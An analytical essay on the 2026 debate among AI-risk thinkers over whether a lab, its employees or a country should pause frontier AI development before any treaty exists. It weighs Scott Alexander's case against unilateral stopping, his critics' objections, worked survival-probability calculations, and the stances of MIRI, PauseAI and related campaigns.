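MIRI's draft agreement assigns duties to countries, so a lab that fears its own technology still has to decide what to do before its government signs anything. In autumn 2026, people who mostly agree that a worldwide pause would be best argued at length about this decision. Scott Alexander started the argument with *Against SURA*, a post opposing the strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His critics object for quite different reasons, which don't all support the same rule.

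### Refusing, pausing and pledging

A lab can act without a treaty in at least three ways. It can permanently refuse to build frontier AI, even if every rival carries on. It can pause first and resume if nobody follows. Or it can keep building and pledge to stop if its rivals stop too.

| Rule | Before rivals respond | If rivals continue | If rivals stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent refusal | Stopped | Stays stopped | Stays stopped |
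| Limited unilateral pause | Stopped | Resumes | Stays stopped while they agree on terms |
| Conditional pledge | Building | Keeps building | Stops |

A lab that quits frontier development for good will stay out whatever a rival does, so its decision puts no direct competitive pressure on the rival to stop. It may still influence voters, governments or the rival's own staff. A limited pause does give the rival a competitive reason to stop, because the paused lab will stay out if the rival stops too but will soon resume if the rival continues.

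A lab can offer the same bargain at less risk by making a conditional pledge. But if two labs each promise to stop once the other does, both can keep building indefinitely unless they also agree on a date or event at which they will both stop.

### What Alexander opposes

Alexander defines SURA, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, as the idea that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He attributes three duties to its supporters. They apply to people and institutions that are "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take the alignment problem seriously:

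- *Companies* must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- *Employees* should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- *Countries* should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to keep racing.

He doesn't object to a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. His Plan A is broader than the AI Futures Project's because it also includes the group's plan for a complete shutdown. He calls everything else Plan C. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A is the best option and worth attempting but probably won't happen, so Plan C worked in many of the futures where humanity survives. On this view, someone who wants to survive should support Plan A without ruining Plan C.

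Alexander argues that SURA ruins Plan C, which needs careful companies at the front of the race with good alignment researchers inside them. If those companies close and those researchers leave without a global pause following, the remaining companies will be the ones that worried least. He also thinks SURA reduces the chances of Plan A.

Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A may well fail and that Plan C would then matter a great deal, and he agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it. But he doubts that one more person or group following it does any damage. He thinks persuading companies to take alignment seriously and raising public awareness each help both plans, though in different proportions. He expects the reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, but admits that the direction of the effect is unclear.

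It is also unclear how many people hold the position Alexander attacks. He claims that SURA has become a consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, the two communities where much of this argument takes place. Mowshowitz says that there is no such consensus, that even a weak version with some fallback is a minority view, and that the full version is rare. Someone can demand that a particular company stop and still have a plan for what comes next.

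### The fallback

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Alexander's fallback in four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

1. Careful AI companies race now and widen their lead over careless ones as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, the careful companies agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
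4. They release it at the last possible moment before the careless companies catch up.

Suppose the careful companies are nine months ahead at the second step. They could stop making their AI more capable, spend about eight months on alignment, and release it in the ninth. A company that stops today instead may have no lead left when those months would be most useful. The AI Futures Project's Plan C follows the same reasoning, with the United States using its lead to work on safety.

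Buterin is a critic, and his summary emphasizes racing more than Alexander does. In a later reply, Alexander wrote that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the most careful companies. He would accept a race if both failed. He also conceded that the careful companies might not reach that agreement.

The plan works only if the companies solve alignment, or at least make enough progress on it, before their lead runs out. As Mowshowitz describes it, Alexander thinks this could succeed if a series of imperfect fixes keeps AI systems well-behaved long enough for them to take over alignment research themselves. Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25% but gave "a really good Plan C+" at least a 90% chance of working. He reasoned that such a plan would be much better than what he expects to happen, so its risk should be a little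 less than half as high.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks the plan could work but sees several ways for it to fail. The fixes might not be good enough even if the labs apply them well, and he considers it very likely that the labs would apply them badly, given how they work now. Even with aligned AI, people might use it in a way that leaves them with no good future, a problem he thinks they can't yet discuss properly in public.

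The 90% figure applies to a very good version of Plan C, with a real lead and competent execution, which Alexander says he doesn't expect in real life. It therefore can't justify what any lab is doing now. His overall estimate, a roughly one in four chance of disaster, is more relevant.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving says that Alexander admits this deep in his own post, and that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for better-designed pauses.

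In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or also small-scale research aimed at making models more capable. The lab moves its staff to alignment and improving products, so it doesn't have to lay them off. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

The company also writes its own definition of the pause, which can be a list of the teams and projects that will stop. A treaty, by contrast, has to define "capability research" in words that fit every lab. The company would say publicly that it wants to strengthen its definition later, with other companies and countries, so that their pauses gradually become compatible.

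Irving's pause answers much of Alexander's complaint. The careful lab keeps its researchers, computing power and income, and can resume frontier development somewhat behind where it would have been. Its alignment researchers stay and gain colleagues. The pause would be disastrous for Plan C only if the lost weeks proved decisive.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the closest real example, since the company set the terms itself and moved staff to safety work, as Irving recommends. But the restart depends on Anthropic's own progress, and the company didn't offer in its announcement to extend the delay if a competitor joined. OpenAI's leaders issued a statement a few hours later, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), but it proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Anthropic showed that a leading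 lab can stop part of its work without waiting for others, but because it didn't ask them to follow, it didn't test whether they would.

An older objection is that nobody would believe such a pause. A commenter in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a halt by one company or country isn't credible without assurances and probably wouldn't change the wider race. Anthropic's delay met similar doubts, but a LessWrong commenter replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. Employees could probably reveal a crude fake, but a company could also delay one project it didn't urgently need and continue the rest.

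Even a believable pause might be too small to matter, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* concludes that limited or temporary restraint can make a significant positive difference. The paper acknowledges that restraint could also let authoritarian countries gain ground, provoke a backlash, or lead to a sudden burst of progress later. Its conclusion fits Irving's proposal, because the lab spends the pause on alignment even if no rival responds.

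### Whether a conditional pledge is easier to get

Alexander prefers conditional pledges because they don't ask a careful lab to fall behind. Protesters wanted each company to promise to stop if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same, which he called "a reasonable ask" in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (March 2026). He reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new Responsible Scaling Policy contained no explicit commitment. Alexander thought a mutual pause was so unlikely that the protests would do more to raise awareness than to bring one about.

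Irving thinks companies would find it harder to keep a conditional pledge than to pause alone, even though a company willing to pause alone should also be willing to pause when everyone else does. To keep the pledge, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, which he says companies don't tend to do. Stopping a particular training run on Monday is a more ordinary decision, which a chief executive can make and managers can carry out.

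If Google announced that it had stopped frontier training but continued to run small experiments, a company that had pledged to stop when its rivals stopped would have to decide whether this counted. Its lawyers, investors and product managers would all have reasons to decide that it didn't. One holdout anywhere in the world would also release every company from the protesters' promise. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the same difficulty, because it also depends on strong evidence about each of them.

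A lab that begins a limited unilateral pause must still eventually judge whether anyone has followed, but it does so after it has already stopped. If the evidence is unclear and nobody can agree, the lab stays paused by default, at least until the deadline it has set, whereas under a conditional pledge every lab would keep building.

Irving's argument shows that the pledge isn't automatically easier to get, but pledges can still be useful. A careful lab can make one today while giving up almost nothing, and having done so publicly would make it harder for that lab to refuse a real offer later. Mowshowitz supports Alexander's even smaller request that Amodei say whether he would welcome a pause by everyone. An answer wouldn't commit Anthropic to anything, but rivals would learn whether an offer to stop together had any chance of success.

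### How likely others must be to follow

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the right to resume. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's chance of survival is 90% under a global pause, 75% in a race that includes the careful lab, and 70% in a race without it. Suppose also that there will be no pause if the lab continues. Continuing then gives a 75% chance of survival.

If the lab refuses permanently, survival is 90% when others follow and 70% when they don't. With *p* as the chance that others follow, stopping is the better choice when:

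90*p* + 70(1 − *p*) > 75

The lab should refuse if it thinks the probability *p* that its example will produce a global pause is greater than (75 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 25%.

Now suppose the lab can resume if nobody follows, and that the lost time lowers humanity's chance of survival from 75% to 74%. Stopping then raises that chance overall if *p* is greater than (75 − 74) / (90 − 74), which is about 6%. A lab could therefore have good reason to pause even if it thinks the pause would most likely fail.

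RogerDearnaley used less favorable numbers in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He imagined a lab that expects an 80% chance of things going well if it moves quickly, but only 60% if anyone else in the race does. He concluded that stopping unilaterally would be "a bad bet". The table applies the same formula to this 20-point gap, keeping the 90% for a global pause, and to a hypothetical pessimist who thinks any race will probably end in disaster.

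| View | Survival under a global pause | Survival in a race with the careful lab | Survival in a race without it | Chance others must follow, permanent refusal | Chance others must follow, pause costing one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 75% | 70% | 25% | 6% |
| RogerDearnaley's gap | 90% | 80% | 60% | 67% | 9% |
| Pessimist | 60% | 10% | 5% | 9% | 2% |

RogerDearnaley is right about a permanent refusal, unless the lab is fairly confident that others will follow. His numbers don't rule out Irving's pause, which would need only about a one-in-eleven chance of success.

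### The numbers people dispute

If a careful lab paused, the competitive pressure that Rodriguez describes would tempt a rival to keep going. OpenAI did copy Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but it gave up far less by doing so than it would by stopping a training run. No frontier lab has offered to stay stopped if others join, so all estimates of how likely rivals are to follow a pause are guesses.

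The calculation assumes that continuing never leads to a pause, which favors stopping. Amodei, however, hopes that a leading company can help bring about a law that slows everyone down. If the lab's continued presence gives a 20% chance of a global pause, continuing yields 78% survival in the starting example. A permanent refusal is then justified only if the chance that others follow is above 40%, and a limited pause only if that chance is above 25%. The limited pause is still worth trying if it raises the chance of a global pause by more than five percentage points.

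The careful lab's participation improves the race by 5 points in the first example and by 20 in RogerDearnaley's. Mowshowitz's low opinion of Anthropic's precautions suggests a small improvement, and Amodei's confidence in careful development suggests a large one. The case for a permanent refusal depends heavily on this number, but the case for a limited pause hardly does, because the lab later rejoins the race.

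A failed pause of six weeks can already use up a good part of a lab's lead, and the same delay will set a lab back further as AI does more of the research. If keeping the right to resume means losing 4 points instead of 1 in the starting example, the pause is worthwhile only if the probability that others follow is at least about 21%, and it loses most of its advantage over a permanent refusal. This is a reason to try a limited pause early, while a failed one would set the lab back less.

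*Whether a global pause would end.* People disagree about whether a pause that keeps everyone alive but prevents superintelligence forever would be good or terrible. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that today's rapid progress depends on enormous investment, that a pause would frighten investors away, and that restarting would be difficult. wolajacy therefore expects that a pause would probably become an "AI winter", in which AI advanced only through slow improvements in computer chips, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

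Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a stop lasting extremely long. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about advanced AI if it would be so valuable. She also considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it for too long. Her view has some historical support, since interest and money returned after both earlier AI winters, though it took years. But governments hadn't forbidden the research then, and the vetoes in a treaty like MIRI's could make a restart slower.

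The disagreement can change whether a global pause is better than continuing. If there were a 20% chance that the pause would never end, and if never developing superintelligence counted as a total loss, the pause in the starting example would be worth 72%, less than the 75% from continuing. Someone who accepted both assumptions wouldn't want a pause even if every lab agreed to one. That may be roughly wolajacy's view, but it isn't Alexander's, since a global pause is his first choice.

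### When a country stops first

The third duty falls on countries, and the calculation differs for them because a government can stop all the labs within its borders at once. An American ban would remove the pressure that Anthropic and OpenAI put on each other. The main uncertainty about others following would then be how likely China was to do so, and the harm from a failed pause would depend on how quickly Chinese labs could catch up without new American models to learn from.

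A country also has ways to influence its rivals that a company lacks, such as trade restrictions, sanctions and military threats. Habryka argued that a government should be willing to risk war if a foreign lab were working toward superintelligence. Alexander answered that this matters only in the small fraction of futures in which the US government takes alignment very seriously and China's doesn't. That is a reasonable forecast, but it also makes his objection to the third duty less urgent. A US government worried enough to ban its own frontier labs would probably use these powers on its rivals too.

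### Whether everyone can claim to be the careful one

Buterin's objection to Alexander's fallback applies however likely others are to follow. He compares the fallback with the view, common in some technology circles, that America should simply build powerful AI first. He thinks the two differ in tone but amount to the same plan: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and we should therefore hurry to build it before the bad guys do. He says he has medium confidence in his arguments.

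Buterin supports the objection with Alexander's earlier *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, which favor those who are right. Alexander counts violence as symmetric and honest debate as asymmetric, because in good conditions the side with the truth can present better evidence. Buterin draws a rule from this, similar to the Golden Rule, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because every group that trusts itself can use the plan.

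The leaders of a Chinese lab see American companies widening their lead and promising to pause later, at a moment of their own choosing, and then to release an AI that reflects values the companies consider good. If those leaders believe, perhaps sincerely, that their own values are at least as good, they have the same reason to go faster. The careful American lab then has a smaller lead and less time for alignment, so the plan works less well as more people adopt it.

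Labs' confidence in themselves makes this worse. One commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of doom very low, possibly below 1%, if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. Whether or not that guess is right, a company that believed this about itself would rather win the race than join a global pause that gave humanity a 90% chance of survival. Several companies could believe it about themselves at once, although only one can be first.

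Buterin goes too far in treating the two plans as practically identical. Alexander would prefer a global pause, and his fallback includes a stop when AI becomes really dangerous. Someone who simply wants America to win has no reason to include either. But rivals can't observe a future stop. Until it happens, a careful lab looks like any other lab in the race, and others have only the reasons it has given them to believe its promises. A lab following Plan C could answer part of Buterin's objection by publishing now what would make it stop and letting outsiders check.

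### Alexander's answer and the choice of analogy

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a long section of Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander says he favors bargains that benefit both sides. But when people try their hardest to reach such a bargain and fail, he doesn't think the next step should be to pressure whichever side is better into "unilaterally surrender[ing]". He offers four comparisons, while admitting that none is perfect:

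- He thinks both major American parties are full of bad people who lie, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let Republicans win.
- He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like everyone to give up nuclear weapons together, but he doesn't think a country should disarm alone while its enemies keep theirs.
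- He hates Twitter, but he stays on it because bad people would dominate the discussion if the good ones left.

Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, thinks these analogies leave out what is wrong with building superintelligence. In one of his alternatives, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group of citizens starts building an army to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had disrupted the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can seize power before a rival does.

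In a third scenario, a social network is so addictive that it is killing its users. Competitors build an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe once everyone has joined. In the last, a company that makes AI safe decides to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

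The first two comparisons are weaker against Alexander than they look, because they are about what a government should do with two dangerous groups when it can stop both. Alexander agrees that governments should stop all the labs if they can. He disagrees with Pace about what to do when nobody is both able and willing to stop them all. The doomsday company is a much better comparison, since its employee has to choose without any authority to appeal to.

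Alexander's comparisons have a different weakness. By his own estimate, a careful lab that builds superintelligence might still kill everyone, whereas a Democratic victory isn't itself the disaster he wants to prevent, and Ukraine doesn't endanger all of humanity by defending itself. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, but countries have kept them for decades without using them, while Plan C requires someone to build superintelligence and release it.

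In these comparisons, Pace assumes that the second group's project is about as deadly as the first group's. If the careful company's device had a 10% chance of killing everyone and the rival's had a 40% chance, many people would find the employee's decision much harder. The comparisons therefore can't settle whether stopping would save more lives, but they are more useful for showing that people may object to some acts even when a rival would do something worse.

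### A duty that doesn't depend on the odds

Mowshowitz thinks that when people are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious response is to stop. Those who continue need a very good reason, and he doesn't accept "someone else would do it anyway" as one. If that excuse worked, it would justify almost any harm that someone else was willing to do.

A strict version of this view is deontological, meaning that it judges some acts wrong whatever their consequences. It might forbid anyone to build a machine with a substantial chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk. Under that rule, a lab would still be wrong to join the race even if joining raised everyone's chance of survival from 70% to 75%. Someone who thinks an innocent person must never be killed to save five others reasons in the same way, and has to accept that more people may die as a result.

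This duty counts against Alexander's position, as Irving's strategic objection does, but it doesn't support Irving's pause. If building is wrong today, it will still be wrong in six weeks when no rival has followed, so resuming then would violate the duty as much as never pausing. Of the three rules, only permanent refusal satisfies the duty, at least until someone finds a way to build safely or the people at risk accept the danger.

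Mowshowitz's own position is less strict. He says he isn't a deontologist, though building superintelligence under these conditions seems to him "rather deontologically evil". He allows that at some point a person may have to do a cost-benefit analysis and go ahead anyway, as long as they don't pretend the act is innocent. In his view, the odds still matter, but the wrongness of building superintelligence counts heavily against it, and a lab needs much better reasons than a five-point gain.

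He also rejects Alexander's comparison between working at a lab and using its products. A person who pays for a chatbot adds very little to a lab's income, while a researcher who improves the next model contributes directly to the danger. The comparison does raise a difficulty for a strict duty, because someone has to decide how much help is too much. A chip designer or a major investor might contribute more than a junior employee.

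Amodei has promised to stop if he no longer believes that safe development is possible, which shows that he accepts a limited duty of this kind. The promise, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, makes no exception for rivals that continue. Read literally, it commits Anthropic to stop unilaterally, depending only on what the company believes about safety. On that reading, he and Mowshowitz disagree about how much risk makes building unacceptable. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised from public shareholders on 19 November adds to the financial pressure against keeping the promise.

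### Quitting as a form of refusal

A single employee can't pause a lab but can refuse to work for it. Under SURA, as Buterin describes it, employees who consider their company reckless should leave at once and then explain their concerns to the media and governments. Someone who quietly leaves for another job does only the first part and probably has little effect unless they are hard to replace.

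Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works. Jacob Coxon's recent case gives some idea of how. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit and warned that AI could kill all humans. In November he pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Giving away equity makes a warning harder to dismiss as insincere, because a critic who keeps shares profits if the lab succeeds. But the publicity from quitting is easier to observe than its results, and Coxon's departure didn't stop Anthropic from building.

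The effect of leaving a lab also depends on the job. When a capability researcher who designs training methods leaves, the lab may slow down a little, and a rival gains relative to it, whereas losing an alignment researcher may make the lab less safe without slowing it at all. Alexander's objection is strongest for the alignment researcher, and the duty as he describes it makes no exception for alignment work. Someone who accepts Plan C would want the capability researcher to think hard about leaving and the alignment researcher to stay.

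On the other hand, a lab can point to respected alignment researchers to reassure the public, and their work can make its products easier to sell. Their resignations may also be the most persuasive, since they have seen the safety problems firsthand. An alignment researcher with unusual evidence of danger could therefore do more good by leaving and describing it, while one whose work no one else would do might do more by staying.

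Employees could also jointly make the kind of offer that Irving wants from a company. A large share of the critical employees at one lab could refuse to work on the next training run while continuing their alignment research, then return to capability work if no other lab stopped. Management would struggle to replace them quickly because so few people are critical to frontier work. This arrangement would avoid the loss of safety staff that worries Alexander, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the work itself is wrong.

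## Where MIRI, PauseAI and other campaigns for a halt stand

MIRI, PauseAI and the groups around them address their main demand to governments, and several say that a company can't solve the problem by stopping alone. Mostly they don't want each lab to stop whatever its rivals do, though Scott Alexander's attack on SURA might suggest that they do. They differ more on how much AI work has to stop, whether one country should go first, and whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

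### What MIRI asks of a lab before there is an agreement

MIRI's draft agreement gives duties to countries, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thinks a lab would achieve little by stopping without an international agreement. "Unilateral stopping doesn't help much," he said in May in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He said that if Anthropic or Google DeepMind slowed down or stopped, the next company in line would take the lead and would be less cautious. He sees the same problem with a stop by the United States alone, since other countries would carry on.

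Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause, but concluded that it should keep building with better safeguards. Scher and colleagues call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risks of misalignment and AI takeover, so no lab can meet their standard by improving its practices. MIRI can therefore think a lab is behaving recklessly without believing that the lab would fix much by leaving the race.

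Bourgon was predicting what a lone stop would achieve. That leaves open whether a lab ought to stop anyway.

Bourgon's prediction may also be too pessimistic by his own account of politics. He thinks an agreement requires leaders who take the danger seriously, and his example is Ronald Reagan. Bourgon says *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, left Reagan depressed for two weeks and did much to persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. If a film can affect a leader that much, so might a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing for fear of killing everyone. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that such a shutdown would send governments a strong signal. Reagan had other reasons to negotiate, so the comparison doesn't prove much. But Bourgon's remark concerned only the effect of a lone stop on the race, and supporters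 of a unilateral stop care at least as much about its effect on politicians.

He views a deal among companies more favorably. He said it would help if the top American and Chinese labs agreed to stop together, and that a joint project would be better than a race. But he doubts they could make this work, partly because the law may treat such a deal as collusion, and he considers private promises too weak for stakes this high. He asked listeners to imagine companies building nuclear weapons and assuring governments that they were being responsible.

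In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher argued that the stop should come soon. He compared waiting to driving toward a cliff in fog, knowing only that the edge gets closer every second. He also thinks a lead over China would give American companies just a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

The case for a halt doesn't depend on near-certainty of disaster. MIRI wrote on its home page in 2025 that human extinction is the default consequence of superintelligence, but Bourgon won't commit to a number. On some days he might put the chance of things going very badly at 75%, and on others at 25%. He considers anything approaching double digits unacceptable when the whole of civilization bears the risk. He pointed out that Amodei has also put the chance of a really bad outcome at 25%. Bourgon's more hopeful estimate is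 about the same as Amodei's, but they disagree about whether it is acceptable for anyone to build the technology at that level of risk.

Bourgon doesn't expect governments to go straight to MIRI's draft. They could begin by agreeing that neither American nor Chinese companies will openly release models with dangerous skills, such as matching the best human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. Each government could check the other's compliance fairly easily by looking at which models its companies had released. This wouldn't slow frontier training, but it would get the two governments used to making agreements about AI. Bourgon doubts they have 10 or 20 years to build up from there.

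### Lab jobs, and what MIRI gives labs credit for

MIRI's leaders have been more direct with individuals than with companies. In his 2023 post *Request*, Nate Soares called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked people who did so for its own sake to stop. He made an exception for those who advance capabilities as a regrettable side effect of alignment research.

Soares's test is about what work a person does, regardless of who employs them. An alignment researcher at Anthropic could pass it, while a professor who finds a cheaper way to train large models could fail. The test is milder than the duty Alexander attributes to SURA's supporters, which would require alignment researchers to quit too. But his request was personal and is three years old, so it is weak evidence of what MIRI would tell a job applicant today.

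Such requests might together create a taboo like the one Bourgon described in a 2026 interview. He said that tens of thousands of people have the skills to make heritable changes to human genes, but scientists agreed not to, and anyone they catch doing it loses funding and colleagues. He hopes a similar taboo would discourage dangerous AI research that inspectors can't see. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because few scientists gave up a fortune by not editing human embryos, whereas AI labs pay very well for capability research.

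Bourgon credits lab leaders mainly with believing their own warnings. He doubts that they talk about extinction to make their technology sound impressive to investors, as some people think, because they were worried before they ran these companies and because such talk attracts regulators. He treats Amodei's and Hassabis's remarks about wanting to go slower as evidence of what they believe. But in May, several months before OpenAI and Anthropic called for binding national rules, he also said that some leaders had watered down their warnings and that their lobbyists seemed to be working hard to avoid regulation.

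MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares had already publicly praised OpenAI in December 2022 for publishing its approach to alignment, although they disagreed with it. OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help align stronger ones. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their argument in a post, where he described this approach as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Yudkowsky and Soares still thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had published it. They argued that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where the company can notice contradictions and outsiders can criticize the assumptions.

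They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, better or worse than OpenAI's. One reader thought it more likely that the companies had done plenty of thinking but hadn't agreed on a document. Others complained that MIRI should have asked the labs before publishing. Bensinger preferred to argue in public, and offered to publicize any correction from the labs' staff.

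In the comments he also wrote that founding DeepMind and OpenAI had been a bad idea. But he didn't think founding such a company was always wrong, since that view would imply that humanity should never build artificial general intelligence. MIRI therefore objects to labs building it now, with current methods and in a race. A lab can earn credit for being open about its plans while doing work that MIRI thinks nobody should do yet.

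### PauseAI would let one country go first

PauseAI is a campaign group organized in more than 15 countries. The current version of its proposal, from October 2024, calls for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

Two statements in PauseAI (2024) seem to conflict. It writes that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, and singles out the United States, or California specifically, as home to virtually all the leading companies. But it also writes that nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for a long time if others don't.

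The statements are compatible if they describe successive stages, in which one country first pauses for a while and uses the time to bring others into a treaty that makes a long pause possible. This reading also fits *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which da Rui and Fournes wrote for the group in 2026. They agree with people inside the race that pausing unilaterally is "no long-term answer".

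However, PauseAI's proposal has no rule for what to do if no treaty is agreed. Suppose the United States paused in January and Chinese labs were still training in July, about when MIRI's researchers think the nearest one might catch up. The US government could continue the pause, resume training, or try to force China to stop, but PauseAI doesn't say which it should do. A Californian pause would also have to cover training that the state's companies do elsewhere, since many of their largest data centers are in other states.

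PauseAI's proposal says what countries should do and does not demand that any company stop by itself. Da Rui and Fournes distinguish between leaders who stay in the race because they think it is inevitable and leaders who are reckless. They want to show the first group a way out and have them ready to sign when their peers do, but their plan does not require any of them to go first. A treaty would bind the reckless leaders.

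The proposal is more detailed about what should stop. A model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP
- people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's

The computation limit is ten times as high as MIRI's ceiling. It is also a little careless, because it is meant to identify models more powerful than GPT-4, but GPT-4's own training is thought to have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP and would exceed it. The capability test matters more now that developers need less computation for the same performance. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the computation limit. But the capability test depends on predicting what a model will be able to do, and MIRI chose to limit computation instead because this is difficult.

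PauseAI is stricter than MIRI on small models. It wants training runs for models above a certain size, for example one billion parameters, to need approval from an international agency. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size on a trillion words or word fragments takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft would not require any oversight of that run.

The agency would also approve releases, but only of models with no dangerous capabilities. Read literally, this rule could keep the best current systems off the market, since a model that can find security flaws for developers to fix can also find them for an attacker. The proposal doesn't specify what should happen to models stronger than GPT-4 that companies have already released.

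PauseAI would let development restart only if developers could guarantee that a model is safe, which is a higher bar than even nuclear regulators set. It would also require strong democratic control over a safe superintelligence, which it considers too powerful for one company or country. PauseAI adds that alignment may be unsolvable, and that if so, nobody should ever train such systems.

Yet PauseAI treats the pause as replaceable. Da Rui and Fournes call it "an instrument" and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They organize around a pause because a movement can rally behind one clear demand but not a carefully hedged list of policies. PauseAI's slogan is therefore a poor guide to which compromises the group would accept, and it might well support a binding law that fell short of a pause.

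Most of PauseAI's effort goes into making such laws politically possible. At its conference in Brussels in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI concludes that politicians who are already persuaded still need pressure from voters. One politician's remark is weak evidence for a whole strategy, though the need for public pressure is common in politics. The group is still small for its aims. It has spent about $600,000 since 2023, and 300 people attended its protest in London, which it calls the largest on AI safety to date.

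### The groups around them

PauseAI US is a separate organization from the international group PauseAI, despite the shared name. Da Rui and Fournes stress that it has a different leadership team and approach, although Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes it as PauseAI's US branch. PauseAI's 2024 thresholds aren't necessarily PauseAI US policy, and a speech by Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, isn't evidence of what the international group wants.

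ControlAI also wants to end the race to superintelligence, but it works mainly by briefing politicians and developing proposals. Da Rui and Fournes class both ControlAI and MIRI as "Reformers" who work inside institutions, while PauseAI organizes the public. The groups can divide the work this way without agreeing on the details of a halt. In 2024, ControlAI published a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, with national laws first and an international system later. MIRI's draft sets no such period, so the halt it proposes could be much shorter or longer.

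Stop AI goes further than any of them, because it wants nobody ever to build superintelligence.

The Stop the AI Race protest, held outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, asked for much less. According to Transformer, its demand was that "CEOs should commit to pause AI development if everyone else does too." A company could have made that commitment and continued training until the others agreed to pause.

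Some people at the rally seem to have wanted more than the conditional promise it officially demanded. One sign read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH", which is a reason to stop whether or not rivals agree. Elmore also gave a speech, but that doesn't commit PauseAI US to the view that a conditional promise is enough.

The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people. Transformer argues that such hedged demands limit how many people a campaign can rally. That may be true, but the protest was also about a danger that most people have never experienced, so its size doesn't show that a blunter demand would have drawn more.

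Team Human, a campaign from October 2026, has a simple demand and a huge potential audience. Its organizers say that YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers have joined. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign wants the United States, China and other major countries to track AI chips, slow down together, and set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It says that "no one can stop alone".

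Team Human's two-sentence statement calls for a slowdown rather than a halt. Amodei wants to slow the frontier too and would like some coordination with China, so he could probably sign it without changing Anthropic's plans. But Team Human also endorses the Superintelligence Statement, so its full position is to slow AI in general and prohibit superintelligence.

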